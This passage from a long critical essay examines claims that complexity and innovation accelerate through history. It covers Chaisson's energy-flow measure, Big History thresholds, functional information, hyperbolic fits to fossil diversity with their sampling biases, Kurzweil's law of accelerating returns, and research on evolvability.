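The rise in Chaisson's values for animals reflects one kind of change, the evolution of warm-bloodedness. He finds no clear differences among fish, amphibians and reptiles, which evolved earlier. Invertebrates are older still but have somewhat higher values, at about 10,000. He concedes that the data show no strong correlation along individual lines of descent, and defends only a trend between broad categories. Even when comparing those categories, he does not always follow his own rule, because his series for animals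 ends with a value for birds in flight, after values for mammals at rest.

If Makarieva's group is right, the graph rises when life appears, stays roughly level for more than three billion years, and rises again when people start to burn fuel. The milestone lists instead show steady acceleration during that long biological period.

### Choosing the mass, the system and the date

Measuring energy flow also requires deciding where a system ends, because that determines its mass. For the Earth, Chaisson counts only the lower atmosphere and the top 30 metres of the ocean, where sunlight drives the weather, and gets 75 ergs per second per gram. Dividing the same energy flow by the whole planet's mass would give about 0.0002. His choice is sensible, since sunlight does not flow through the Earth's core, but it changes the result by a factor of more than 300,000.

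For human society, he divides the world's energy use, about 19 trillion watts, by the mass of the people alone. He leaves out buildings and vehicles, comparing them to clothes, which don't count toward body weight. But most of this energy flows through engines, furnaces and power stations, so his calculation includes the machines' energy use but not their mass. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham et al., 2020) estimates that everything people have built and manufactured weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including that mass reduces society's value to less than 200, below that of the average plant.

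The dates also involve choices. The 2011 table dates animals to 500 million years ago and gives them a value of 40,000. The 2014 paper gives 40,000 as the average for mammals, which appeared about 200 million years ago, and only 4,000 for the fish of 500 million years ago. The entry for plants similarly combines the age of the earliest photosynthetic microbes with a value calculated from modern forests. Researchers can't measure the metabolism of extinct species, so values for the distant past come largely from living relatives. Korotayev and LePoire themselves list energy flow throughout history among the data that researchers still need to collect and check.

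Finally, the graph depends on which systems are plotted. Many systems that arose recently have low values. White dwarfs, the remnants of stars like the Sun, have values of about 0.002, but Chaisson does not count them as stars. Cacti are among the least efficient plants at capturing sunlight, and a pencil lying on a desk uses no energy. A graph of everything that has ever originated would have points at every height near the present, and only its upper edge would rise. This edge marks the highest value so far, so it can never fall, and it would rise from time to time even if new systems had random values.

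### A ranking or an acceleration

If all six points are correct, they rise by a factor of a million in 12 billion years, which is about twenty doublings, or one every 600 million years on average. If that rate had been constant, the growth would be exponential and the points would form a straight line on Chaisson's graph.

The actual rate varies without a clear trend. From the Milky Way to the Sun, the value doubles about every 3.5 billion years. Between the Sun and the Earth, the doubling time is about 190 million years. It then lengthens to 280 million years between the Earth and plants and 460 million between plants and animals, before dropping to 140 million between animals and human society. Growth therefore slows for much of the history of life. If the value for fish at 500 million years ago were used, the doubling time before that date would exceed a billion years.

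These rates also do not track the growth of any single thing. The Sun did not develop into the Earth's atmosphere, and the two formed at nearly the same time. The six points are better evidence for a ranking of different things than for a process that sped up.

Chaisson often finds that the value rises and then levels off within a single type of system, and he suggests that the whole curve may be a sum of such S-shaped pieces. LePoire similarly views history as a logistic curve with an inflection point near the present.

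The series for human societies is better evidence of acceleration because it follows one lineage and one kind of activity. The table uses the 2011 values.

| Group | Years ago | Energy rate density | Doubling time since the previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines | 3 million | 20,000 | – |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 40,000 | 2.7 million years |
| Farmers | 10,000 | 100,000 | 220,000 years |
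| Industrial societies | 200 | 500,000 | 4,200 years |
| "Technologists" | 0 | 2 million | 100 years |

The last two rows need correcting. The value for industrial societies 200 years ago corresponds to 2.7 kilowatts per person, which is the world average Chaisson gives for today. The value for technologists is the average for the United States. The 100-year doubling time therefore comes from comparing today's world average with that of one of the richest countries. If the world average is dated to the present, the doubling time since the beginning of farming is about 4,300 years, still far shorter than before. Human energy use per person has clearly accelerated, but this supports the claim only for the period since people mastered fire, less than a thousandth of the history of life.

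### The thresholds of Big History

Big historians usually organise the same history around thresholds instead of plotting a number. David Christian, who gave Big History its name, identifies eight thresholds.

| Threshold | Years ago (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Big Bang | 13.8 billion |
| First stars | 13.6 billion |
| New chemical elements from dying stars | soon after the first stars |
| Sun, Earth and planets | 4.6 billion |
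| Life | 3.8 billion |
| Humans with collective learning | 200,000–300,000 |
| Farming | 11,000 |
| Modern revolution | 250 |

A change is a threshold if existing ingredients combine, under the right conditions, into something more complex with new properties. For example, gravity pulled hydrogen and helium together into stars, which could fuse light elements into heavier ones, unlike loose gas. Collective learning, the sixth threshold, means that people share knowledge through language so well that it accumulates from one generation to the next.

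Fred Spier, another founder of the field, uses energy to explain such changes. In his account, which P2P Foundation's *Power Density* reproduces, complexity emerges when energy flows through matter, but only under "Goldilocks" conditions, neither too hot nor too cold, neither too dense nor too thin. Life as we know it, for instance, needs liquid water.

Chaisson dislikes the name and objects that it relabels an idea scientists already had: every complex system has an optimal range of energy flow, below which it starves and above which it is destroyed. He also argues that surroundings alone do not make anything complex and that energy flow is the likely cause. The two positions are closer than his tone suggests, since in both, complexity requires an energy flow within limits that depend on the system.

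Neither position provides a cut-off between a threshold and a lesser change. The origin of complex cells, when one cell took in another, also combined existing ingredients into something with new abilities. Chaisson considers it perhaps second only to the origin of life, yet neither it nor the origin of animals is among the eight thresholds. Three of the eight concern only humans. Chaisson calls Big History "provincial" because it follows the events that led to humans and ignores most of what happened elsewhere.

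These choices make sense in a course. Christian developed his approach as a university teacher, and the eight thresholds later provided the structure for a free online course for schools. A story in eight steps is easy to remember, and asking about ingredients and conditions at each step helps students connect astronomy with history.

The thresholds are of little use as data on acceleration. About nine billion years passed between the first new elements and the Earth, less than one billion between the Earth and life, and almost four billion between life and humans. The later intervals are far shorter, but all fall within the history of our own species. Life is more than 10,000 times as old as the next threshold, humans, so the series also lacks the regular spacing of Modis's and Panov's lists.

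### Functional information

Other researchers measure complexity by information. Panov and colleagues mention one such measure, the length of the shortest text that describes a structure. The very early universe scores low, because a list of particles and fields plus a temperature was enough to describe it. But a jar of air would score high if the text had to record the position of every molecule, although nothing in the jar is organised.

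Functional information avoids this by asking what an arrangement can do. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed the idea in 2003, and he and the mineralogist Robert Hazen developed it with colleagues in *Functional information and the emergence of biocomplexity* (2007). Let F be the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform a given function at least as well as some chosen level. The functional information at that level is

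I = −log₂ F.

A string of ten DNA letters, with four choices for each letter, has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them attach to a certain molecule with at least the required strength, F is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one does, the functional information is 20 bits. A jar of air has little functional information for almost any function, because nearly every arrangement of its molecules would serve equally well.

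In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Michael Wong, Hazen and colleagues proposed a general law that functional information increases when many different configurations of a system undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply it to stars and minerals as well as to life, because they count persistence as a function. A mineral, for example, may survive heat and water that would break up most other combinations of atoms.

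The law is broader than Chaisson's rule and offers more explanation of why complexity should grow, but it does not predict how fast. Calculating a value is also much harder than dividing watts by kilograms. Researchers can test or estimate what fraction of the alternatives work for a short molecule, but nobody can do this for a whole cell, let alone a city. The result also depends on the function chosen. The same protein may score high for digesting sugar and close to zero for carrying oxygen, so researchers again have to decide what to measure.

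Functional information has been estimated over time in at least one case. In *Open-ended versus bounded evolution* (2024), Hazen and Wong estimated it for minerals at nine successive stages of Earth's history by comparing the chemical formulas of actual minerals with all those that the available elements could form. It rose at every stage, as their law predicts. They also concluded that natural minerals may now be close to the maximum, so the series supports growth towards a limit. No comparable curve appears to exist for the whole path from galaxies or the first cells to computers. Drawing one would require a function that all of them perform. Persistence is the obvious candidate, but it would rank a four-billion-year-old grain of zircon above any civilisation.

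## Fossil counts and the hyperbolic growth of biodiversity

Palaeontologists count the kinds of animals alive at different times, which is simpler than measuring complexity. They include every kind they can identify, so the result depends little on anyone's view of which kinds are important. The series covers the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years and about a seventh of the history of life. Shells and bones have been common enough during this time to leave a good fossil record.

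### Sepkoski's compendium

The American palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski searched the scientific literature for the first and last known fossils of every genus of marine animal. A genus is a group of closely related species (*Panthera* includes lions, tigers and leopards), and related genera form a family. Genera are a useful compromise because fossil species are often hard to tell apart, while families are so broad that their number may hardly change when many species die out.

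Researchers measure the diversity of an interval by counting every genus whose known history overlaps with it. A genus with fossils 300 and 250 million years old counts throughout the 50 million years between them, even if no rocks from that time contain its fossils.

In 2005 the biologist Alexander Markov showed a graph of the number of marine genera at a conference in Dubna, near Moscow. In the same session Korotayev, whom he had never met, showed a graph of China's population from 700 BC to 1851. In *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, Korotayev, Markov and Grinin recall that the two curves looked strikingly similar. Korotayev was already using hyperbolas to describe population growth, and he and Markov tried fitting one to the fossil data.

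### A hyperbola through the counts

In *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend*, Markov and Korotayev (2007) proposed that the number of genera, N, grows hyperbolically, with dN/dt = kN². Their curve for marine genera is N = 183,320/(37 − t), where t is time in millions of years, with the present at zero and the past negative. It gives about 320 genera for 540 million years ago, 640 for 250 million, 1,340 for 100 million and 4,950 for today. The next doubling would take 18.5 million years, and the formula becomes infinite 37 million years from now.

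Their Russian book *Гиперболический рост в живой природе и обществе* ("Hyperbolic growth in nature and society"; Марков and Коротаев, 2009) also covers families, species and life on land. The marine series uses 30,065 genera over 169 intervals. The data on land life come from *The Fossil Record 2*, a compendium of families that the British palaeontologist Michael Benton edited in 1993.

| What the curve describes | R-squared, hyperbola | R-squared, exponential | t* (millions of years from now) |
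|---|---|---|---|
| Marine families | 0.77 | 0.56 | 100 |
| Marine genera | 0.85 | 0.46 | 37 |
| Marine species (calculated) | 0.91 | 0.51 | 35 |
| Land families | 0.95 | 0.87 | 38 |
| Land genera (calculated) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 29 |
| All families | 0.96 | 0.80 | 70 |
| All genera (partly calculated) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 30 |

Three of the seven series include estimates. Markov estimated the number of marine species by multiplying the number of genera by an average of the ratios between higher ranks, such as genera per family and families per order. No complete compilation of land genera existed, so the two men calculated their number from the number of families, assuming the same relationship as in the sea. The high R-squared values for these series are therefore weaker evidence than those for marine genera and for families.

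The comparison may also have put the exponential at a disadvantage by fitting it to the logarithms of the counts. The exponential gives only 2,029 marine genera today, less than half the hyperbola's figure. A logarithmic fit would produce this kind of shortfall because it gives a 10 per cent error the same weight at 300 genera as at 5,000. Even if every point lay exactly on the published hyperbola, an exponential fitted to the logarithms would end at about 2,150 genera and have an R-squared of roughly 0.74 when measured against the counts themselves. Fitting it directly to the counts would raise the R-squared to about 0.90. The gap between the exponential's 0.46 and the hyperbola's 0.85 therefore probably exaggerates the hyperbola's advantage.

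Markov and Korotayev also claim that a hyperbola fits the data better than logistic curves do. They point out that earlier researchers had to divide the Phanerozoic into pieces and choose new parameters for each, whereas one hyperbola covers all of it. They attribute the remaining deviations to cycles and random events, as they do for China's population.

The fossil curve avoids the main fault of Kurzweil's log-log plot because its arithmetic doesn't force the number of genera to rise towards the present. But its points are not independent. The intervals average about three million years, so a genus that survived for thirty million years appears in about ten consecutive counts. A smooth curve can fit such data with a high R-squared without describing the process that produced the data.

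The fossil curves become infinite between 29 and 100 million years from now, far later than the dates of 2029 and 2027 that Korotayev obtained from the milestone lists. Between ten million years ago and the year 2000, the curve for marine genera rises by 27 per cent, while the value given by his equation for the canonical milestones rises by a factor of about 345,000. So the two series follow the same type of rule at best. Korotayev and Markov claim only this much when they compare the mechanisms behind fossil diversity and human population.

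They also do not expect the number of genera to become infinite. Most of their graphs flatten somewhat over the last 30 million years, especially those for families. They regard this as either a pause or the start of a permanent slowdown, and think hyperbolic growth could continue for a few tens of millions of years at most.

### How diversity might feed on itself

If each genus had a constant chance per million years of producing another, growth would be exponential. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate per genus to rise. Korotayev and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen.

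One explanation for hyperbolic growth is that genera last longer when there are more of them. A community with more species has more predators, prey and competitors to keep any one population within limits. If a species becomes rare, its food recovers and its predators decline, which helps it recover too. If it dies out, a relative may take over its role and evolve a similar shape, so palaeontologists assign both to the same genus. More genera make communities more stable, so fewer genera die out and the total grows faster.

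New genera can arise more easily when species create opportunities for one another. A coral reef, for example, shelters fish, which feed parasites and larger fish. Korotayev and colleagues compare such species to inventors whose inventions let the Earth support more people.

A simple version of the model uses the number of genera, N, and the average number of species in one community, X:

dN/dt = aNX and dX/dt = bNX.

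Each quantity speeds up the other. N and X rise in step, so both must become infinite on the same date.

The published curves contradict this. In the 2009 book, Markov and Korotayev fit hyperbolas to the palaeontologist Richard Bambach's 1977 estimates of X. The R-squared is 0.95 for coastal communities and 0.92 for the open sea, but the curves become infinite 19 and 20 million years ago, respectively, while the curve for N becomes infinite 37 million years in the future. The reported significance levels also imply that each curve for X, which has three adjustable parameters, was fitted to only five data points.

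Bambach himself saw steps in his data, not a smooth acceleration. In his 386 communities, the average number of species was about 1.5 times higher from the middle Palaeozoic to the Cretaceous than in the Cambrian, and changed little during that time. It then doubled soon after the extinction of the dinosaurs.

Markov and Korotayev also test whether growth was hyperbolic or exponential by comparing the number of genera gained per million years with N, the number existing at the time. The gain should be proportional to N² if growth was hyperbolic and to N if it was exponential. They find that N² fits better, but they compare only three averages, one for each era of the Phanerozoic. Growth was faster in the Mesozoic than in the Palaeozoic mainly because fewer genera died out, and it sped up again in the Cenozoic mainly because more appeared. They conclude that different feedbacks dominated at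 different times, though two unrelated changes would produce the same figures.

Continental drift also complicates the explanation for the land data, because the feedback needs communities that can exchange species. Markov and Korotayev reply that their curve reflects only land masses that kept at least occasional contact. South America was long isolated, and its fossils show no clear hyperbola. This agrees with their explanation, but a single continent with a patchy record is a weak test.

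Markov had earlier proposed a model without such feedback. In *Mechanisms Responsible for the Increase in the Taxonomic Diversity in the Phanerozoic* (2002), he argued that the data poorly support the idea that the rate at which new genera appear depends on how many already exist. He assumed instead that genera appear at a constant average rate and that some are much hardier than others. Fragile genera vanish while hardy ones accumulate, so diversity rises. But if the proportion of hardy newcomers stays the same, the rise must slow, because as genera accumulate, extinctions offset more of the constant supply of new ones.

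### Ceilings and open frontiers

Sepkoski interpreted his counts as a series of logistic phases. He divided marine animals into three "evolutionary faunas", which dominated the sea in turn. Trilobites are typical of the Cambrian fauna, shellfish called brachiopods of the Palaeozoic one, and clams, snails and fish of the modern one. Each fauna had a higher ceiling on its diversity than the last. This explains why the number of genera stayed roughly level for much of the Palaeozoic, whereas a single hyperbola would rise throughout.

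Benton proposed a continuing exponential expansion with no ceiling, interrupted by mass extinctions, in which life keeps finding new ways to live. His best case is life on land, where plants, insects and four-limbed animals colonised an almost empty environment. In Markov and Korotayev's figures, an exponential accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in the number of land families and a hyperbola for 95 per cent, but the hyperbola gives too many families for the early period on land. Markov and Korotayev answer that the first land communities still depended on the sea and that soil microbes, fungi and worms left few fossils. This may be right, but they go further and count the mismatch as an additional argument for their model.

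Benton and Sepkoski disagreed about what limits a species. If competitors limit it, diversity should level off once the available roles are filled. If the only limit is its own ability to enter new environments, diversity can keep growing. Markov and Korotayev object that both views treat the biosphere like amoebae multiplying in an aquarium and ignore how species help one another.

The shape of the diversity curve, and therefore which model fits it best, depends partly on the taxonomic rank counted. In 2003, Abigail Lane and Benton found that counts of orders, a rank above families, look more logistic, while counts of genera and species look more exponential. Any number of new species can arise within an existing order, so the number of orders may level off while the number of species continues to climb. Markov and Korotayev found that a hyperbola also fits genera better than families, and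 species better still.

### Why young rocks contain more genera

All these models describe known fossils. The true number of genera may have followed a different curve, because the fossil record improves towards the present.

The best known is the Pull of the Recent, which the palaeontologist David Raup described in the 1970s. Biologists know today's animals far better than those of any past period. If a living genus has a single fossil, from 50 million years ago, the usual method counts the genus in every interval since then. An extinct genus with one fossil of the same age is counted in only one interval, even if it survived for another 45 million years.

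A calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a genus lived through five intervals and had a 30 per cent chance of leaving a known fossil in each. If it is extinct, the count for the middle interval includes it only if there is a fossil from that interval, or fossils from both before and after. The chance of this is 48 per cent. If the genus is still alive, no later fossil is needed, and the chance rises to 66 per cent. The count is therefore over a third higher for living genera than for the same number of extinct ones. Many genera from 20 million years ago are still alive but very few from 400 million years ago are, so the effect grows towards the present.

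Palaeontologists also find fewer genera where less rock survives. Erosion has removed many old sediments, and heat and pressure have altered others, a loss related to the thinning that Sadler measured. Young sediments are often soft, so collectors can sieve out small shells that would stay locked in hard limestone. Many shells are made of aragonite, a mineral that tends to dissolve in older rocks.

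Correcting fossil counts for the amount of rock may also remove some of the real change in diversity. When the sea level rises, shallow seas flood the edges of continents, leaving more sediment and giving marine animals more room. The amount of rock and the diversity of marine animals may then rise together.

Finally, palaeontologists have not searched everywhere equally. They have studied Europe and North America most, and both lay closer to the equator in the Palaeozoic. Since warm seas usually hold more species, this bias makes older faunas look richer relative to younger ones, the opposite of the other biases' effect.

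### Comparing samples of equal size

Sampling standardisation corrects for unequal collecting effort. Suppose two periods each had 100 equally common genera. A collector who picks up 100 random specimens from the first can expect to find about 63 genera, while one who picks up 500 from the second can expect about 99, so the second period seems far richer. If a researcher repeatedly draws 100 random specimens from the larger collection and averages the genus counts, the result for the second period is also about 63. Researchers can also avoid the Pull of the Recent by counting only genera found in an interval, not those inferred from earlier and later records.

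In *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008) applied such methods to a new database representing 3.5 million specimens. They reproduced the steep rise in the Cretaceous and Cenozoic with the older methods, but standardised samples and more robust counting gave a modest rise, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous. Diversity in the Neogene, which began about 23 million years ago, was less than twice its level in the middle of the Palaeozoic.

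The fitted hyperbola does not fit the corrected data. It rises almost ninefold between 400 and 13 million years ago. It nearly quadruples from the middle of the Cretaceous to the present, a period in which the corrected data have no clear trend. A hyperbola that only doubled between 400 and 13 million years ago would become infinite about 370 million years from now. Its bend would be so slight that no one could reliably distinguish it from an exponential amid the extinctions and recoveries.

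Samples with equal numbers of specimens can still cover different amounts of the globe, so in *The spatial structure of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity* (2020), Roger Close and colleagues compared diversity within regions. They found that diversity varied about as much between regions as between periods. The environment, especially the extent of reefs, explained much of the variation, while a sustained increase through time explained little. This is further evidence against hyperbolic growth, and it weakens the case for steady exponential growth in marine diversity.

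Markov and Korotayev defended the fossil record in their book, writing that by the end of the twentieth century most specialists considered it good enough to show the main trends. Markov had also compared different taxonomic ranks and concluded that the Pull of the Recent and the loss of older fossils had little effect on the shape of the curve. In *Modeling of Biological and Social Macrotrends*, Grinin, Markov and Korotayev later reprinted the 2007 and 2008 curves and argued that the biases affecting the richness of single communities largely cancel out.

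In 2004, Andrew Bush and Richard Bambach compared communities from the middle Palaeozoic and the late Cenozoic. Samples of 100 specimens contained an average of 9.5 genera in the older communities and 19 in the younger. Bush and Bambach then allowed for three biases. Dissolved shells might have hidden up to 29 per cent of the older diversity. The younger figure had to be at least doubled because of continental drift, and raised by about 9 per cent because so many of the samples came from near the shore. After these corrections, diversity had increased by a factor of between 3.0 and 3.7.

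This is a serious argument because it shows that corrections can steepen a trend as well as flatten it. But much of the result depends on the doubling for drift, and Alroy and colleagues found less than a twofold increase at high latitudes, at low latitudes and within local communities. Even if Bush and Bambach are right, a comparison of two periods cannot show whether growth between them was hyperbolic, exponential or stepwise. The defence is stronger for life on land, which the study of marine invertebrates did not cover, but there an exponential fits almost as well as a hyperbola even before any correction.

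### Genera and major innovations

Even if the number of genera did grow hyperbolically, it would be a poor measure of the pace of major innovations, because a new genus of clam counts as much as the first animal with eyes. The Cambrian explosion happened when the curve was at its lowest, and the later rise consists largely of variations on the body plans that appeared then.

Markov and Korotayev's list of great reorganisations of marine life shows no acceleration either. It includes the early Cambrian and Ordovician expansions and the mass extinctions at the ends of the Permian and the Cretaceous, roughly 540, 480, 250 and 66 million years ago. The intervals are about 60, 230 and 185 million years. They remark that evolutionary breakthroughs caused the early changes, while later ones required a catastrophe to clear away the existing communities. The greater stability that lets genera last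 longer in their model may thus also make fundamental change harder.

Having more genera would not by itself speed up major innovations if each new genus has the same small chance of starting one. The pace would then depend on how many genera appear per million years, not on how many exist. In Markov's 2002 model, that number is constant on average, so innovations would arrive at a steady rate. The later book reports more new genera per million years in the Cenozoic than in the Mesozoic, which would allow some acceleration, but Cenozoic rocks are the youngest and easiest to search, which may explain part of the difference.

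## Theories of why change should speed up

Milestone lists, fitted curves and fossil counts can establish at most that change has sped up. Claiming a common cause takes a theory, and the usual one is about information. Living things and societies adapt by storing information, varying it and keeping what works. They have done this in several media, or carriers: first genes, then nervous systems, language, writing and computers. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

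1. Each new carrier stores and varies information faster than the one before.
2. Each carrier builds on what the earlier ones produced.
3. The rate of innovation therefore rises with what has already accumulated.

### How fast the carriers work

The table gives round textbook figures. A DNA letter has four possible values, so it holds two bits.

| Carrier | Time from one copy to the next | Copying speed |
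|---|---|---|
| Bacterial genes | 20 minutes at best | 2,000 bits per second at each copying point |
| Human genes | 25–30 years | 100 bits per second at each of many thousand copying points |
| Nervous systems | Each animal learns afresh | Slow imitation at best |
| Speech | Seconds | About 39 bits per second |
| Writing | About a year for a hand-copied Bible | About 200 sheets an hour on an early hand press |
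| Computers | Under a second for a short text | A billion bits per second on a fast home connection |

The first premise does not hold for genes alone, because generations grew longer as bodies grew larger. One human generation lasts as long as about 700,000 generations of bacteria dividing at their fastest. If innovation depended on how often genes are copied, evolution should have slowed down on the way from bacteria to humans.

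Nervous systems react within a fraction of a second, even though Kurzweil estimates that each connection in the brain performs only about 200 calculations per second, roughly ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001. However, what an animal learns is usually lost when it dies, so little knowledge accumulates.

Language improved on genetic inheritance mainly by letting people learn from anyone, at any age, and pass the lesson on the same day. The gain in speed mattered less, since a parent passes on about six billion bits of DNA per generation, an average of 7 bits per second, and speech is only five or six times faster. Writing is hardly quicker to read than speech is to hear, but it lasts, and one text can reach thousands of people. Raw speed jumps only with computers, which transmit information about 25 million times faster than speech.

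Copying speed sets only an upper limit on how fast innovation can happen. A computer can copy the plan for a new crop in a second, but a farmer still needs a season to find out whether it grows.

The second premise is sounder, since writing needs language and language needs brains. This explains the order in which the carriers appeared, but not the timing. A new carrier also does not speed up the old ones. Beavers, for example, did not evolve faster after people learned to write.

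### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns adds a second feedback loop to this argument. He holds that every evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. As the process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, which speed it up further. In his examples, DNA gave cells a digital record of earlier evolutionary experiments, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion allowed organs such as the brain to develop rapidly, and computer-aided design helps engineers build the next generation of computers.

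Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over and keeps the overall trend going. His main evidence is computing, which passed through five technologies between the electromechanical calculators of 1890 and the integrated circuit. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000.

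This evidence comes from one industry over one century, and nothing in the argument guarantees a successor each time. In *Postscript Re*, a reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) proposed that evolution contains many exponential processes, but that each is local and bounded. He compared the growth of many dinosaurs to an arms race. Extrapolating the trend would have predicted descendants as big as the universe, but the race stopped and other races replaced it. Lanier also remembered the social reforms of the 1960s, when plotting the steps from 1776 through women's suffrage to animal rights could have given a curve that pointed to a singularity in about 1969.

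The disagreement is about what connects one S-curve to the next. In computing, each technology did the same job as its predecessor, so one measure covers them all, but no such measure covers both the increase in dinosaur size and the increase in brain size.

Kurzweil also put the law into equations. He assumed that the power of computers, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build them, W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

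dW/dt = c·W,

an ordinary exponential. To match the falling doubling times he added spending on computers, which he assumed to grow exponentially at a rate g. Then

dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W, which gives W(t) = W₀·exp[(c/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

If c is 10 per cent a year and g is 5 per cent, knowledge grows at 10 per cent a year at first, 20 per cent after 14 years and 40 per cent after 28, which is double-exponential growth. The solution printed in his essay is a slower curve, whose exponent grows only as t², but the formula he fitted to the computing data is a true double exponential.

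The extra acceleration comes entirely from spending, which grows at a fixed rate regardless of what computers can do. This leaves out the second feedback loop in his law, in which success attracts more resources. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, the equation would become dW/dt = c·W². Its solution is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, which he considers implausible. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever, so the double exponential must also end eventually.

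### What the feedback must look like

The conclusion that innovation increases as knowledge accumulates is compatible with very different growth curves. The table assumes that the stock of knowledge takes 100 years to double for the first time.

| Yearly additions are proportional to | Years for successive doublings | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the stock | 100, 141, 200, 283 | Slower than exponential |
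| The stock | 100, 100, 100, 100 | Exponential |
| Square of the stock | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | Hyperbola |

In all three cases people add more each year than the year before. The first case would apply if discoveries became harder to make as knowledge grew. The information argument gives no reason to prefer one case to another, so by itself it predicts neither exponential growth nor a singularity.

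Korotayev and Markov (2015), in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, call the feedback behind exponential growth first-order and the feedback behind hyperbolic growth second-order. Combining ideas might produce second-order feedback, because each idea becomes more productive as the stock of ideas grows. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 20 can form 190 and 40 can form 780. If a constant share of all pairs led to something new each year, the number of new ideas per year would grow roughly as the square of the stock. But people have to try the pairs, and the number of people able to do so may not grow fast enough.

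For the intervals between milestones to shrink as they do on Modis's canonical list, each milestone must multiply the rate at which milestones arrive by a constant factor, which averages just over two. It is easy to believe that writing or the printing press had this effect, but hard to see why the first orangutan would have.

New carriers could speed up history without any feedback of this kind. If each carrier works at a steady pace, and each is faster than the last, the rate of innovation stays level while one carrier leads and jumps when the next takes over. The size of each jump and the length of each level period depend on the carriers, so there is no reason for them to follow a common curve. On Kurzweil's axes, the milestones of each period would form a flat row.

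Malkov explains the hyperbolas in a related way in *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution*. In his mathematical model, periodic revolutions open new ecological niches, and hyperbolic growth is a transition that accompanies this expansion. On this view, a hyperbola may describe the transition from one level to the next rather than the whole series of levels.

The appearance of new carriers cannot by itself explain the canonical list, because the intervals also shrink when no new carrier appears. The interval after the Cambrian explosion lasts 220 million years. The interval that ends with the first stone tools lasts 2.9 million years, about 1/76 as long, and it ended before language could have begun, even on Szathmáry's early date. Unless the list's compilers created this pattern through their choice of events, evolution by genes must itself have sped up.

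### How evolution might get better at evolving

Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. *How Evolution Got So Good At Evolving* (Cowing, 2025) illustrates it with the spread of antimicrobial resistance and how quickly new viruses evade vaccines. If evolvability rose over time, later lineages could innovate faster than earlier ones with the same kind of genes.

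Richard Dawkins popularized the idea in "The Evolution of Evolvability" (1988). His computer program drew branching figures from a few numbers that served as genes, and he bred the figures by selecting those he liked. When he added genes for symmetry and for repeated segments, the program could produce many forms that no amount of selection had given him. He suggested that real embryos had gone through similar changes. The first segmented animal need not have survived better than its rivals, but its descendants could vary in useful new ways, and so segmented animals spread around the world.

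In 1996 Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg explained what makes some organisms easier to improve. They started from a problem familiar in computer science, where random changes to an ordinary program almost always break it. In organisms, whether random changes can help depends on how genes map onto traits. If a mutation has an even chance of improving each trait it affects, one that affects two traits will improve both in one case in four, but one that affects ten will improve them all in only one case in 1,024. Wagner and Altenberg therefore emphasised modularity, in which a gene mostly affects traits that serve the same function.

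Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart looked for such arrangements in cells and embryos. In a 1998 paper and in their book *The Plausibility of Life* (2005), they pointed out that animals share very old core processes, such as cell signaling, movement and division. New traits mostly come from using these processes at different times, in different places and in different amounts. Some of the processes also adjust by themselves. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it, so a longer leg does not need a separate mutation for each.

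Selection favours what works now, so it is puzzling that it could prepare organisms for the future. In "How Can Evolution Learn?" (2016), Szathmáry and the computer scientist Richard Watson (not the Watson of the hard-steps model) compared evolution to a neural network. Training a network on examples strengthens the connections that gave good answers, and the network can then respond sensibly to new examples. Selection similarly strengthens links between genes whose combined effects have succeeded. Later mutations then tend to change traits in combinations that worked before, such as legs that lengthen in pairs. This can happen without foresight if the future resembles the past in some respects. But just as a network that fits its examples too closely fails on new ones, a lineage may become too specialised to handle a new kind of environment.

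The geneticist Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that biologists were too quick to credit selection with producing evolvability. Modular genes can arise through mutation and chance, especially in small populations, where selection is too weak to remove slightly harmful changes. A feature may therefore make evolution easier without having spread for that reason. Sexual reproduction also makes it harder for selection to favor evolvability. A gene that raises the mutation rate gains little from the useful mutations it causes, because the reshuffling of parents' genes in every generation soon separates it from them.

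Evolvability can also arise as a by-product of selection for something else. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection, then selected for a new colour. The strong selection had produced proteins that folded more reliably and tolerated mutations better, so they reached the new colour sooner.

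The acceleration argument depends on evolvability rising, whatever the cause. But Lynch's objection removes the main reason to expect a steady rise. If chance produced much of today's evolvability, evolvability could just as well have fallen in some lineages and periods.

### Breeding bacteria that evolve faster

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a three-year experiment that makes it easier to answer whether selection can favour evolvability at all. The experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common bacterium. One form of it makes cellulose and builds a mat that floats on liquid, while the other makes no cellulose but lives in the mat.

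The experiment forced lineages to alternate between the two forms. A single mat-builder started one culture, and after six days the team looked for mutants that had stopped making cellulose. One such mutant started the next culture, which had three days to produce a mat-builder again. Because every culture grew from one cell, each change of form needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to change form in time, the team declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. Selection therefore acted both on cells within each culture and on lineages, according to how reliably they could change form.

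There were four groups of eight lineages, and they fared differently:

- In two groups, the successful lineages lost genes for repairing DNA, and their mutation rates rose 300- and 350-fold throughout the genome.
- One group died out at the 48th change of form.
- In the last group, which completed 80 changes, the overall mutation rate stayed normal, but a single gene became extremely prone to mutation.

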